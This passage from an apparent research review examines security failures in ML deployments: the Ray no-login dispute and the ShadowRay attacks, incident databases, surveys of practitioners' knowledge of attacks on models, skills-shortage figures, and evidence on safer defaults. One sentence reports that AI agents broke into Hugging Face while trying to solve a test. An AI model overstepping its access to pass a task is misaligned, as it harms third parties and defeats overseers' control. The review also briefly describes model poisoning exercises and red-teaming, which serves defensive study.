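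Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) sets out the company's reasoning:

1. Ray's purpose is to run whatever code its users submit.
2. Anyone who can reach the control page therefore already has permission to run code, by design.
3. The trust boundary has to be around the whole cluster, and the operator has to keep untrusted machines outside it.

Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give users false confidence and lead them to fail to isolate their clusters. It concluded that the missing login was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of defence.

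Bishop Fox based its case on Ray's default settings, which let a stranger run or delete jobs, read any data in the cluster and, in a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, try to obtain credentials that gave broad control over the operator's other machines. Ray's documentation described an optional form of authentication, but an operator who used it still could not let a colleague view the control page without also letting them run code.

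Anyscale's argument also assumes that operators know they must isolate Ray, but Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* gives reasons to doubt this. Many ready-made templates for installing Ray made the control page listen on all of a machine's network connections. Ray's guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, also encouraged users to expose the page. Operators who used these templates or followed the guide would have broken the isolation rule that Ray's security depended on.

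OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but includes Anyscale's objection and is marked as disputed. The CVE programme uses this label without deciding which side is right. Oligo found that many automatic scanners ignored disputed entries, so a company could scan its systems and receive no warning.

In November 2025, Anyscale added token-based login to Ray. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it "a missing layer" in Ray's security. The login was off by default, and the security company VulnCheck registered that default as a second vulnerability, with a severity of 9.3. The CVE programme rejected the new entry six days later because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the entry conflicted with the earlier one. A vendor can therefore influence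 whether an unsafe default counts as a vulnerability by stating in advance that the operator is responsible for security.

A related flaw later weakened Anyscale's original argument. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to a list of those that attackers were using. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that developers who ran an older version of Ray on their own computers could be attacked just by visiting a malicious web page, which used their browser to send commands to Ray. The attack could work even if the developer kept Ray off the internet, as Anyscale advised. Saglam points out that an access token would have blocked it.

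Anyscale has since moved towards its critics' position. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Ray's developers advise operators to distribute tokens before upgrading, because every machine in a cluster needs the same token.

The company's worry about false confidence still has some merit. Ray's tokens never expire, and anyone watching an unencrypted connection can read them. In the survey about Keras's "safe mode", the name alone seemed to reassure people. But requiring a login would have stopped the simplest attacks on Ray, in which strangers submitted programs without credentials.

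### How attackers used open Ray clusters

Oligo reported the first known wave of attacks in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each containing many machines. The attackers mostly used them to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also held database passwords and keys for services such as OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. With this access, an attacker could also have stolen a model or tampered with its training.

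Oligo suggests that the attacks began on 5 September 2023, about a week after Bishop Fox's private report and before the flaw became public. The attackers' server began accepting connections on that date, but it may have had another use at first, and the first mining program Oligo found dated from February 2024. Oligo also estimated that the compromised computing power was worth almost a billion dollars. This is the value of equipment the attackers might have controlled, and the victims' losses may have been much smaller.

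*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, which Oligo discovered in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's scheduling functions to spread their program to every machine in a cluster. They limited it to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention and shut down rival groups' mining programs. When the code-hosting site GitLab removed their files, they moved to GitHub within days. *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that by January 2026 several established botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were using the same weakness.

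Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the public internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. But they also call the growth tenfold, which would imply a starting figure of over 20,000. The total includes some decoys and comes from Shodan, which greatly overcounted an industrial control system in an earlier case. It is also hard to reconcile with Censys's lower count a month earlier, which covered 44 AI products. Exposure may well have grown, but these numbers do not show by how much.

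### Causes and the knowledge needed to prevent them

Raff and colleagues describe an older, contrasting case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations while in use. In 2016, Twitter users taught it to write racist messages. This took no technical skill, but preventing it would have required Tay's makers to understand how strangers' messages would change the model.

| Case | Main cause | Did prevention require knowledge of machine learning? |
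|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage link | Setting; the design of the tokens hid it | No |
| DeepSeek's database | Setting | No |
| Moltbook's database | Setting | No |
| McHire | Setting (default password) and a missing permission check, which may be a design flaw or a bug | No |
| Paradox staff accounts | Stolen credentials | No |
| Ray clusters | Design (no login by default) and setting (open port) | No, but operators had to know that the control page could run code |
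| Tay | Design | Yes |

A security engineer who had never trained a model could have prevented every case except Tay and the Proofpoint spam filter, if someone had told them that the system existed and what it did. Proofpoint's filter exposed its scores, which let researchers copy its model. Knowledge of machine learning also helps engineers judge how serious a fault is. Someone reviewing Microsoft's storage link would have needed to know that loading a model file can run code to see why permission to change the files was so dangerous.

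A shortage of experts alone does not explain these cases. Microsoft employs many security specialists, but none of them noticed a link that its AI researchers had published. Wiz recommends that security teams work more closely with AI researchers and see more of what they do. Hiring more people who know both security and AI could help with this, but requiring a security check for every public link might have worked as well.

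Oligo blames the Ray attacks partly on a lack of knowledge, arguing that AI experts are not security experts. Its evidence is that the industry experts it consulted did not know about the function that accepts programs or about the CVE. It does not say how many experts it consulted or how it chose them. The misleading installation guides and the scanners that raised no alert are at least as good an explanation, since they would have misled a security expert too.

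Several cases had more than one cause. In one example that Hammouchi and Lenzini cite, Ollama had an ordinary bug in its handling of file paths, which attackers could exploit over the internet when operators used the network setting that Ollama recommends for sharing a server. A table with only one cause per incident would omit either the bug or the setting, although removing either would have prevented a remote attack.

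### What incident databases add

Several organisations collect and categorise incidents. OECD's *Microsoft AI Researchers Leak 38TB of Sensitive Data via Misconfigured Azure Storage* (2023) is an entry in an AI incident monitor, with an AI-written summary. The entry classes the leak as an AI incident because AI researchers caused it while sharing models. AVID similarly includes the Ray flaw because many developers use Ray to build and run AI systems.

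MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OSV's record for the Ray flaw links to an ATLAS case study. Such catalogues give defenders a common vocabulary and let them look for patterns across cases.

The entries rarely provide independent evidence. The OECD's entry on Microsoft and AVID's entry on Moltbook both describe discoveries by Wiz. The Ray flaw has a CVE, two other advisory numbers in OSV's record and an entry in AVID, so adding up entries from different databases would count it several times. Coverage also depends on the definition of an AI incident. If a company's accounts department leaked a storage link, it would be the same mistake as Microsoft's, but it would not be in these databases.

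### Which incidents become public

Wiz found three of the main cases, so its choice of targets affects the public record. It examined DeepSeek and Moltbook because they were in the news, and found the Microsoft link while searching for misconfigured storage. Researchers might never notice a similar fault at an obscure insurer. Wiz and Oligo also have a commercial interest in publicising such problems.

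Some faults are also much easier to find than others. An outsider can find an open database in minutes, but a few planted examples in a company's training data may leave no visible sign. Raff and colleagues looked for documented attacks on models and found few, and one survey of poisoning they reviewed identified no real cases. As with gradient attacks, the lack of records is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. The large share of simple security faults in the table is therefore partly due to how researchers search.

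Victims often have reasons not to disclose attacks, such as protecting their reputation or avoiding lawsuits. Oligo did not name the companies whose Ray clusters it found under attack. Some victims do not know they were attacked, and even those that report an attack may not know who was responsible. According to SANS (2026), Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI stated five days later that its own AI agents had carried it out while trying to solve a test.

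Incident reports also leave out systems where nothing went wrong, so they cannot show whether complex deployments are riskier. Suppose researchers learn of 40 incidents among 8,000 large deployments and 10 among 1,000 small ones. The large deployments have four times as many known incidents, but the small ones have twice the incident rate (1% compared with 0.5%). In practice, nobody has a reliable count of either group. Even with reliable counts, large companies might look worse than they are, because more researchers examine their systems.

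## Interviews, questionnaires and workforce surveys on who has the expertise

In interviews and questionnaires published between 2020 and 2023, many people who built machine learning systems knew little about attacks on models, and few had defences against them. Workforce surveys since then report a serious shortage of "AI skills", but they rarely separate the ability to secure AI from the ability to use it. Several studies also found models that nobody was responsible for securing, a problem that more training alone would not fix.

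### What practitioners knew about attacks on models

Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, apparently because it adds three government bodies that did not give a usable answer.

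These organisations probably knew more than most. Ten of them worked in cybersecurity, and another 12 in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, government and banking. When Siva Kumar's team asked which attack would hurt them most, the most common answer was poisoning (10), followed by model theft (6). Nobody chose the supply chain or flaws in third-party software, although both were on the list. Each respondent could pick only one attack, so they may still have worried about the others. Code audits have since found many faults in both areas that nobody chose.

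*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) describes an online questionnaire that 94 people completed in 2020. The researchers removed the students, which left 83 people. Later papers differ in how they describe the study. For example, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) refers to interviews with 72 people.

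The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, and 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. Some 65% said that securing models was important or very important, but they knew no more about the subject than the others. Higher degrees made no detectable difference either, but knowledge tended to increase with years spent working with machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36. Most respondents (73%) had learned about the subject through practice, and 30% had learned about it at university.

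The true level of knowledge may have been lower. The survey was introduced as being about security and privacy, and only 6% of the 1,471 people who opened it finished. People interested in security were probably more likely to continue.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, avoided this problem by recruiting through a freelancing site without mentioning security. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly half did not know that the field existed. Only one had put any defence in place, only one had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored models for attacks.

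Mink and colleagues also asked how people in the field learn. Participants mostly studied what a project, an employer or a degree required, and these requirements almost never covered attacks on models. Company security courses taught them to choose good passwords and recognise fraudulent emails. The three participants who had come across attacks on models at university could each name at least one threat, but none of them could describe a defence concretely.

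A larger survey suggests that people can worry about attacks without understanding them. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners to rate several attacks, including one the researchers had made up, in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Respondents rated the invented attack less relevant than the real ones, but some still reported high concern about it.

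In the same survey, before naming any attacks, the researchers asked respondents what security challenges they faced with AI. They counted 35 mentions of ordinary security problems, such as access control, and 21 of attacks on models. Only five respondents described an incident that the researchers could identify as an attack on a model, and two of them doubted that the incident was deliberate.

None of these studies asked about prompt injection, and most predate the spread of language models that use tools. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) reports that practitioners' awareness is low, but it is a literature review that relies partly on the questionnaire from 2020, so it cannot show whether awareness has improved.

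### Ordinary security mistaken for protection of the model

The insurer's login page keeps strangers away from the fraud classifier. It does nothing to stop a policyholder from logging in and submitting one claim after another to see which gets paid. Practitioners often missed this distinction. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at small European companies and recorded several examples:

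- One participant, asked about inputs altered to fool a model, said that an attacker would need to know which keys the company used.
- Another thought that membership inference would require someone to log in to the company's computer. The attack needs only the model's answers.
- A third said that anyone who wanted to poison the model would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. An attacker could instead have uploaded poisoned data as an ordinary user.

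Mink and colleagues found the same mistake in companies whose customers could query a model directly. One participant believed altered inputs were dangerous only if an intruder got deep into the company's internal systems. Another, who worked in banking, felt safe because the security team was the first line of defence. Some misunderstandings appeared while the interviewers were explaining the attacks, and clearing them up took a detailed discussion.

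Many of the security staff interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues wrongly assumed that popular tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks on models. They may have thought that large companies would have tested their own software.

Some of the answers researchers classed as confused were partly right. When Bieringer's team asked about backdoors in models, one participant said the only way to install one would be through a malicious Python module. There are other ways, but the worry was reasonable, since code that comes with a model can take over the computer that loads it. Participants also tended to describe a whole chain of programs, not just the model. Some had useful defences without thinking of them as such. For example, three companies had people check the system's work for reasons unrelated to security.

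The studies mainly measured knowledge of attacks on models, but few publicly reported incidents involved such attacks. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that ignorance of machine learning security caused the reported incidents. If Raff and colleagues are right that many companies can do without more robust models, low concern may also be reasonable.

### Whether background affects concern and settings

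Security and machine learning professionals may see different dangers. Kakkad and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used an online survey to test whether people trained in security worry more about attacks on models than people trained only in machine learning. They asked respondents about their education and work experience in each field and compared the answers with their level of concern.

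| Background | p-values for the two measures (education and work) | Linked to concern at the usual threshold of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.017 and 0.035 | Yes, both |
| Machine learning | 0.056 and 0.101 | No |
| Privacy | 0.001 and 0.06 | One of the two |

A p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none exists. The results fit the idea that security training makes people more alert, but the survey had only 12 respondents. Ten had worked with machine learning, which left two people for comparison. With six tests, one may also pass the threshold by chance. A strict correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.008, which neither security result meets. The paper appeared in 2026, but the researchers recruited some of the respondents at a conference in 2023.

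In their survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues similarly found that people who knew about attacks on models were more concerned about them. Knowledge may cause concern, or people who are already worried may read more about the subject.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their projects. About 33% let outsiders send inputs to the model and see the outputs, and 25% gave outsiders no access to the model, its data or its outputs. Roughly 16% allowed unlimited queries. Respondents who knew about AI security did not differ from the others in the access they allowed.

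This result counts against the idea that better-informed people leave less of a system open. But a product's purpose may determine how open it is before anyone considers security. The insurer's website has to accept claims from the public, however much its engineers know. Expertise may have more influence on finer settings, such as the number of decimal places in a score, which the comparison did not test.

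In the same survey, 72% of respondents said that outsiders could not access their training data. Yet at least 42% of this group took some of that data from public sources, which an attacker could poison, so practitioners may overlook this form of access. Of all respondents, 48% took models made by others and trained them further, as the insurer did.

### Claims about the size of the shortage

The best-known figures on staff shortages come from ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. ISC2 estimated that the world needed 10.2 million cybersecurity workers in 2024, up from 9.5 million a year earlier, according to ASIS International, an association for security managers. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* (2024) reports that 67% of ISC2's respondents said they were short of staff. About 90% reported skills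 gaps in their teams, and AI was the largest gap.

ISC2's 2025 survey had 16,029 respondents. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* reports that 41% named AI as the most pressing skills need and 36% named cloud security. Respondents also considered the lack of skills a bigger problem than the lack of staff. SANS reached a similar conclusion from a survey of about 1,000 people. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% of organisations say their teams lack the right skills to defend against current threats.

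All these surveys cover security work in general, and "AI skills" can mean either securing AI systems, such as stopping a customer from misusing the insurer's chat assistant, or using AI for security work, such as sorting through thousands of security alerts with a language model. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) is about the second kind of work. It covers how AI has changed the time staff spend on hands-on tasks (35% of respondents said less, 32% more) and how important it is to know when to trust AI's output. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) likewise studies how security teams at 17 organisations view language models as tools for their own work. A company could therefore close its "AI skills gap" with people who use AI for security work and still have nobody who can secure a model.

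| Source | Figure | What respondents or analysts were counting | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS International, citing ISC2 | 10.2 million workers needed | Security staff that organisations would need | How many jobs employers would pay for |
| ASIS International, citing ISC2 | 67% short of staff | Professionals' views of their own workplaces | Whether candidates or money are lacking |
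| SecurityInfoWatch, citing ISC2 | 41% name AI skills | The most pressing skills need | Whether people need to secure AI or use it |
| SANS | 60% lack the right skills | Organisations' views of their own teams | How many lack machine learning security skills |

A stated need for more staff is also different from a vacancy. Suppose the insurer dismisses two of its ten security staff to save money. The remaining eight may truthfully say that they need two more colleagues, but the company is not trying to hire anyone, so training more engineers would not enlarge the team.

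Something similar seems to have happened on a larger scale. ISC2's estimate of the need rose, while new cybersecurity job advertisements fell in LinkedIn's data for several countries, including the United States, Singapore and France. In the 2025 survey, 36% of respondents reported budget cuts and 24% reported layoffs (ISC2, 2025). Computer Weekly's *Constrained budgets left security teams short-handed in 2025* (2025) calls tight budgets a key driver of the skills shortage.

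ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) lists stagnant wages among the things that affect job satisfaction. Wages would normally rise if employers were competing for too few candidates, so this suggests that a lack of money explains part of the general cybersecurity shortage. Specialists in machine learning security may be an exception. One of Mink's participants, who worked in defence, thought a company would need three or four "very expensive individuals", at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. This is one person's estimate, from an industry that faces unusually capable attackers.

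A skill can be in short supply only if employers want it. In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations in Siva Kumar's study were ready to assign staff to work on attacks on models. Mink's participants said that clients and managers rarely knew or cared about such attacks. Some had taken security certificates because clients insisted on them, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in machine learning security. At that time, people may have lacked the skill mainly because few employers were paying for it. The 41% figure suggests that employers now want some kind of AI skill, but it doesn't show that they want machine learning security skills.

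ISC2's survey comes closest to linking missing skills with misconfiguration. In it, 88% of respondents had at least one security incident or operational problem they attributed to a skills shortage, and misconfigured systems were among the common results. But respondents judged the causes themselves, and nobody checked whether better-staffed teams made fewer mistakes. Another listed result, giving critical work to underqualified staff, is more a description of the shortage than a consequence of it. SANS counted only breaches tied directly to missing skills, and its figure was 27%.

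ISC2 sells certificates and SANS sells courses, so both benefit commercially from a finding that existing staff need new skills. The finding may still be true, but their surveys are weak evidence of how much training would help.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts, who were leaders in industry, government and civil society, to rank possible measures. The experts judged an open collection of trusted tools, guidance and teaching materials to be the most cost-effective. Training or hiring more specialists was not among the ten measures they judged most important. They were concerned largely with protecting the most advanced AI systems, so an ordinary insurer might rank the measures differently. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, such as those on security testing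 and audits.

### How many people have both skills

The practitioner studies allow a rough estimate of what share of people who work with machine learning also understand security, but no study counts the total number of people who understand both.

| Study | Who or what it counted | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Knowledge of machine learning and security | 30% |
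| Grosse and colleagues | The same 139 | Knowledge of both, and of attacks on models | 17% |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 14 practitioners who gave their background | Some training in all three subjects | 21% |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Working knowledge of attacks on models | 18% |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Access to colleagues who were experts in both fields | 5% |

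The figures of 17% to 21% are close but measure different things, and the three samples share a bias. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities for machine learning security, and 11% of their respondents worked for IT security organisations. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined, some because they felt they knew too little. The respondents also rated their own knowledge. Someone can know the attacks and still be unable to describe a defence, as Mink's three university-trained participants showed.

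It is plausible that up to 30% of practitioners have some knowledge of both machine learning and security, and that well under 17% could secure a model unaided. The studies do not support a more exact figure. They also sampled mainly people who work with machine learning, so they cannot show how many security engineers understand models, and they give no basis for a worldwide total.

Even if few practitioners are experts, many teams could include one if companies spread them evenly. If 17% of practitioners had all three kinds of knowledge and joined teams at random, a team of seven would have a 73% chance of including at least one. If the share were 5%, the chance would still be 30%. Yet only one of Mink's 21 participants had expert colleagues to consult. Either the true share is very low or the experts work together in a few places. Bieringer's sample is weak evidence for the second explanation,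 since two of the three people with training in all subjects worked for the same company and the third worked in cybersecurity.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a more recent study, also found mixed backgrounds among people who test language models. It is based on interviews with 22 people involved in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Fourteen described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and seven said they focused on safety or security. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about the staff an insurer could hire.

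### Who is responsible for a model's security

An expert can prevent a fault only if checking for it is part of someone's job. Boenisch and colleagues asked respondents who took care of the security of machine learning models where they worked. Most named themselves, a group of colleagues or a designated expert, but some, from companies of every size, answered "nobody". Others commented that the IT department or whoever deployed the model was in charge.

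The interviews show how machine learning security can end up being nobody's responsibility. Only one of Mink's participants worked somewhere with a team dedicated to attacks on models. Others assumed that the job belonged to security programmers, web developers, IT staff or the company's owner, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. In Bieringer's study, four of the 15 participants considered someone else responsible, such as another team or the client.

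Teams that worked on the same model often knew little about one another's work. Some data scientists did not know how their company collected its data or whether anyone had checked it, and a data engineer did not know what the models would do with it. Several participants considered the data safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. This separation helps poisoning attackers, who act while one team is collecting data and cause damage that appears later in another team's model. The participant from banking had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two lived in different worlds.

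Teams could share information through written records, but Appel found that documentation standards for models and datasets leave out security. An engineer who takes over the insurer's classifier might learn how accurate it is but not that outsiders can see its scores.

Responsibility for security can also become unclear when companies rely on outside suppliers. Organisations that rented machine learning services told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they expected the provider to supply robust models. One of Boenisch's respondents trained and stored models with cloud companies and hoped that the default security was enough. Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said they could test their own protections but had to trust their suppliers, so they could not assure their clients that their AI systems were secure.

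However, suppliers sometimes pass the responsibility back, as Ray's maker did to operators. The same could happen at the insurer. Its data scientists might rely on the security team, the security team on the provider of the language model, and the provider on customers to decide which tools the model may use. Nobody might then check the tool that releases emergency payments, even if everyone involved is competent.

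Some deployments have no owner because managers do not know about them. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) studies this problem by interviewing managers in critical infrastructure, such as energy or transport, whose staff may use AI tools without permission. The researchers chose interviews because they believed logs, surveys and incident reports could not adequately reveal such use.

Testing can also be split among people in different roles. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who were involved in red teaming or worked closely with it, including in-house testers, outside contractors, engineers who tested alongside their other duties, and product managers. A contractor may find a fault but lack the authority to fix it.

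According to Mink and colleagues, security tasks without an owner tended to remain undone. There were exceptions, such as a participant who removed private information from a dataset without being asked because it seemed right. The study did not compare models with and without a named owner, so it cannot show how many faults clear responsibility would prevent.

A named owner would also need time and authority. One of Mink's participants said project schedules were so short that there was "no time nor energy" to build defences. Another said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model to gain better protection, because errors cost it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt.

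## Tests of training, safer defaults and automated review

The argument that a shortage of expertise causes faults in machine learning deployments has three steps:

1. Preventing some faults takes knowledge of both machine learning and security.
2. Few people have both.
3. Companies therefore deploy systems that nobody with both kinds of knowledge has checked, and these contain more faults than they otherwise would.

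Some faults, such as fraud scores with too many decimal places, take machine learning security knowledge to prevent, but most of the well-documented incidents needed only ordinary security knowledge. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, list eight roles in a machine learning operation and the security knowledge each one needs. The engineer who oversees the models, for example, needs to understand the security of both machine learning and ordinary IT. They tested this plan for a team by trying out protections on a system that detects pedestrians, but they did not compare teams.

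Surveys support the second step but give only rough figures. The third step is the least certain, because it assumes that people who know about a danger will act on it. Three other explanations do not depend on a shortage of experts, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too few people with both skills | Similar deployments have fewer faults when a trained person works on them |
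| Unsafe defaults | Faults cluster in products that start out open, and decline when the maker changes the default |
| Haste | Skilled teams make the same mistakes when they are short of time |
| Weak incentives | Owners leave known faults in place until a fault costs them money |

The same fault can fit all four explanations. If the insurer's retrieval store has no password, an engineer who understood the danger would have set one. An engineer with another week, or a manager who feared a fine, might have done so too. A database that refused to start without a password would have made the extra knowledge, time or fear of a fine unnecessary. So a remedy can work without identifying the original cause. For example, a safer default can close a hole even if operators still lack the knowledge to close it themselves.

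Some evidence suggests that incentives are weak. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. Both statements concern computer systems in general, and neither distinguishes owners who ignored a fault from owners who didn't know about it.

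The two commercial agents that Eykholt and colleagues broke into came from companies with stricter coding standards and formal security reviews than most open-source projects have. The makers of the second product had imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a place to experiment and expected customers to add protections before using their agents for real work. More expertise or a rule about who was responsible for which protections might have changed that decision.

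### Training

To test the first explanation directly, researchers would have to train some teams, leave others untrained and count the faults in the systems each group builds. If 20% of untrained teams left a database open and training cut that to 10%, a study would need about 200 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The available evidence is much smaller. Kakkad and colleagues designed two security exercises in which students earn a "flag", a piece of text that proves success, and gave them to 15 students at Carnegie Mellon. The students had 15 minutes for each:

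- In the first, they typed sentences about bakery products into a program that retrained itself after every entry. They had to raise its confidence above 80% on six test sentences. Twelve students succeeded.
- In the second, they had to poison a shop's chatbot by feeding it misleading messages until it mistook the best-selling cookie for another product. Nobody succeeded.

Eight of the 15 participants considered the time for the second exercise sufficient, so lack of time may not have been the only obstacle. Ten specialised in information security and only two in artificial intelligence. Their failure suggests that skill in ordinary security does not quickly transfer to attacking models, although the exercise may have been set at the wrong level.

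Kakkad and colleagues evaluated the exercises by asking students about their attitudes before and after. Afterwards, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. Agreement that they were a good way to learn security fell slightly. The study had no untrained comparison group and did not follow the students into later work, so it cannot show whether any of them went on to build safer systems.

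Knowing about a danger may also not be enough to avoid it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them write or repair code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, including people who had just described the relevant weaknesses in the interview. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number who didn't mention it as 12 of the 14.) Only two noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out.

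The two came from different experience groups, and every group included engineers who missed serious problems. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of experience, and it included nobody senior. One participant also said he accepted code in the study that he would not have accepted at work. Still, the interview came first and should have made everyone think about security, so the result is evidence against the idea that informing people is enough.

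Reminders shown while developers work may do more. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment by Serafini and others in which developers received insecure suggestions that appeared to come from ChatGPT. Developers often trusted the suggestions, but used less of the insecure code when they also saw security prompts and guidelines. This was a controlled test on a single occasion, so it doesn't show whether people would start ignoring a reminder they saw every day.

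### Safer defaults

The database program MongoDB did not require a login unless the operator switched one on. *SoK* (2016), a review of traps in the design of network protocols, reports that more than 40,000 unprotected MongoDB databases were on the internet on 10 February 2015. MongoDB's maker then did a major rewrite of the documentation instead of changing the default. A later scan cited in the review still found more than 175,000 open copies of MongoDB and two similar programs, Redis and Memcached. The two counts cover different products, so they do not measure the effect of the rewrite, but many servers evidently remained open despite clear instructions.

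Comparisons between database products give some evidence that safer defaults help. *NoSQL security* (2022) reports that databases that require a login by default (MySQL, CouchDB and Cassandra) mostly did better in a scan than those that don't (Redis, Memcached, MongoDB and Elasticsearch). *Data security as a top priority in the digital world* (Nikiforova, 2022) reports that the same scanning tool could connect to 90% of the Elasticsearch databases it found and none of the CouchDB ones. Redis is an exception, because the tool could connect to only about one in ten Redis databases even though they don't require a login by default. Other differences between the products, including who uses them and for what, may also explain the results.

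A change within one product is better evidence, because much else stays the same. Karl, Musch and colleagues (2022), in *No Keys to the Kingdom Required*, examined 25 popular applications with control pages that can run code or manage data. Nine were unsafe as installed, and only three of those nine carried a warning. Five more were easy to make unsafe by changing a setting or exposing a port. Another four had been unsafe until their makers changed them:

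| Application | Version and year | What the maker changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, which builds and tests software | 2.0, 2016 | Installation creates an administrator account with a random password |
| Jupyter Notebook, used for writing and running code | 4.3, 2016 | Installation generates a random password |
| Joomla, which manages websites | 3.7.4, 2017 | Anyone connecting a new site to a remote database without the local password first has to delete a randomly named file on the server |
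| Adminer, which manages databases | 4.6.3, 2018 | The program refuses empty passwords |

Some website software lets the first visitor choose the administrator's password, so a stranger who arrives before the owner has finished installing it can take over the site. Joomla's change guards against this because only someone who already controls the server can delete the file.

Karl and colleagues scanned the internet and found 4,221 installations of these applications that anyone could take over. More than half were still open four weeks later. They also set up decoys for 18 applications and recorded 2,195 attacks in four weeks, which compromised seven of the 18. They conclude that applications with safe defaults are considerably less prone to compromise. People who install updates are probably more careful in general, which could explain part of the difference between old and new versions.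 But a random default password also protects careless operators, so the default very likely explains some of the difference.

Later scans of AI software fit this pattern. Nine years after the change, 14% of the Jupyter Notebook servers in Hou's sample answered without a login, compared with 80% of the Ollama servers, though some of those that didn't answer may have been offline. The 14% also shows that operators can undo a safe default, in Jupyter's case by setting an empty password. In Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn*, a researcher says attackers in such campaigns almost always get in through badly deployed services of this kind.

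Newer AI tools have repeated the mistake of leaving logins off by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way of connecting language models to outside tools through small programs called MCP servers. At first these mostly ran on the user's own computer, where the operating system restricted access. The protocol later added support for network connections. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that the standard command for creating a server still produces one that accepts network requests without a login. It recommends requiring a login by default, so that developers would have to switch it off deliberately.

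Ray offers the best chance of a proper before-and-after test because its recent versions turn the login on by default. A scan that records version numbers could show whether the share of open clusters drops among operators who upgrade.

### Automated review

A program that checks settings or code could in principle apply a few experts' knowledge to thousands of deployments. How well such programs have worked so far depends heavily on the type of fault.

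Karl and colleagues tested two leading commercial security scanners on their 18 unsafe applications. One detected five and the other three. Many scanners look only for recognised vulnerabilities, and the makers of such applications often regard open access as a feature. The scanners may have improved since 2022, but scanners that skipped disputed vulnerabilities later missed Ray's lack of a login for a similar reason.

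Looking at source code instead, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a scanner on 14,353 MCP servers from the protocol's public registry. The scanner searches for 31 suspicious patterns in the text of a program. Kraishan then checked 42 alerts of each of seven types by hand:

| Type of fault | Alerts that were right, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Using outside software without fixing its version | 39 |
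| Passing a caller's access token on to another service | 33 |
| Accepting network requests without a login | 30 |
| Fetching any web address a caller supplies | 30 |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 16 |
| Permissions broader than the task needs | 10 |
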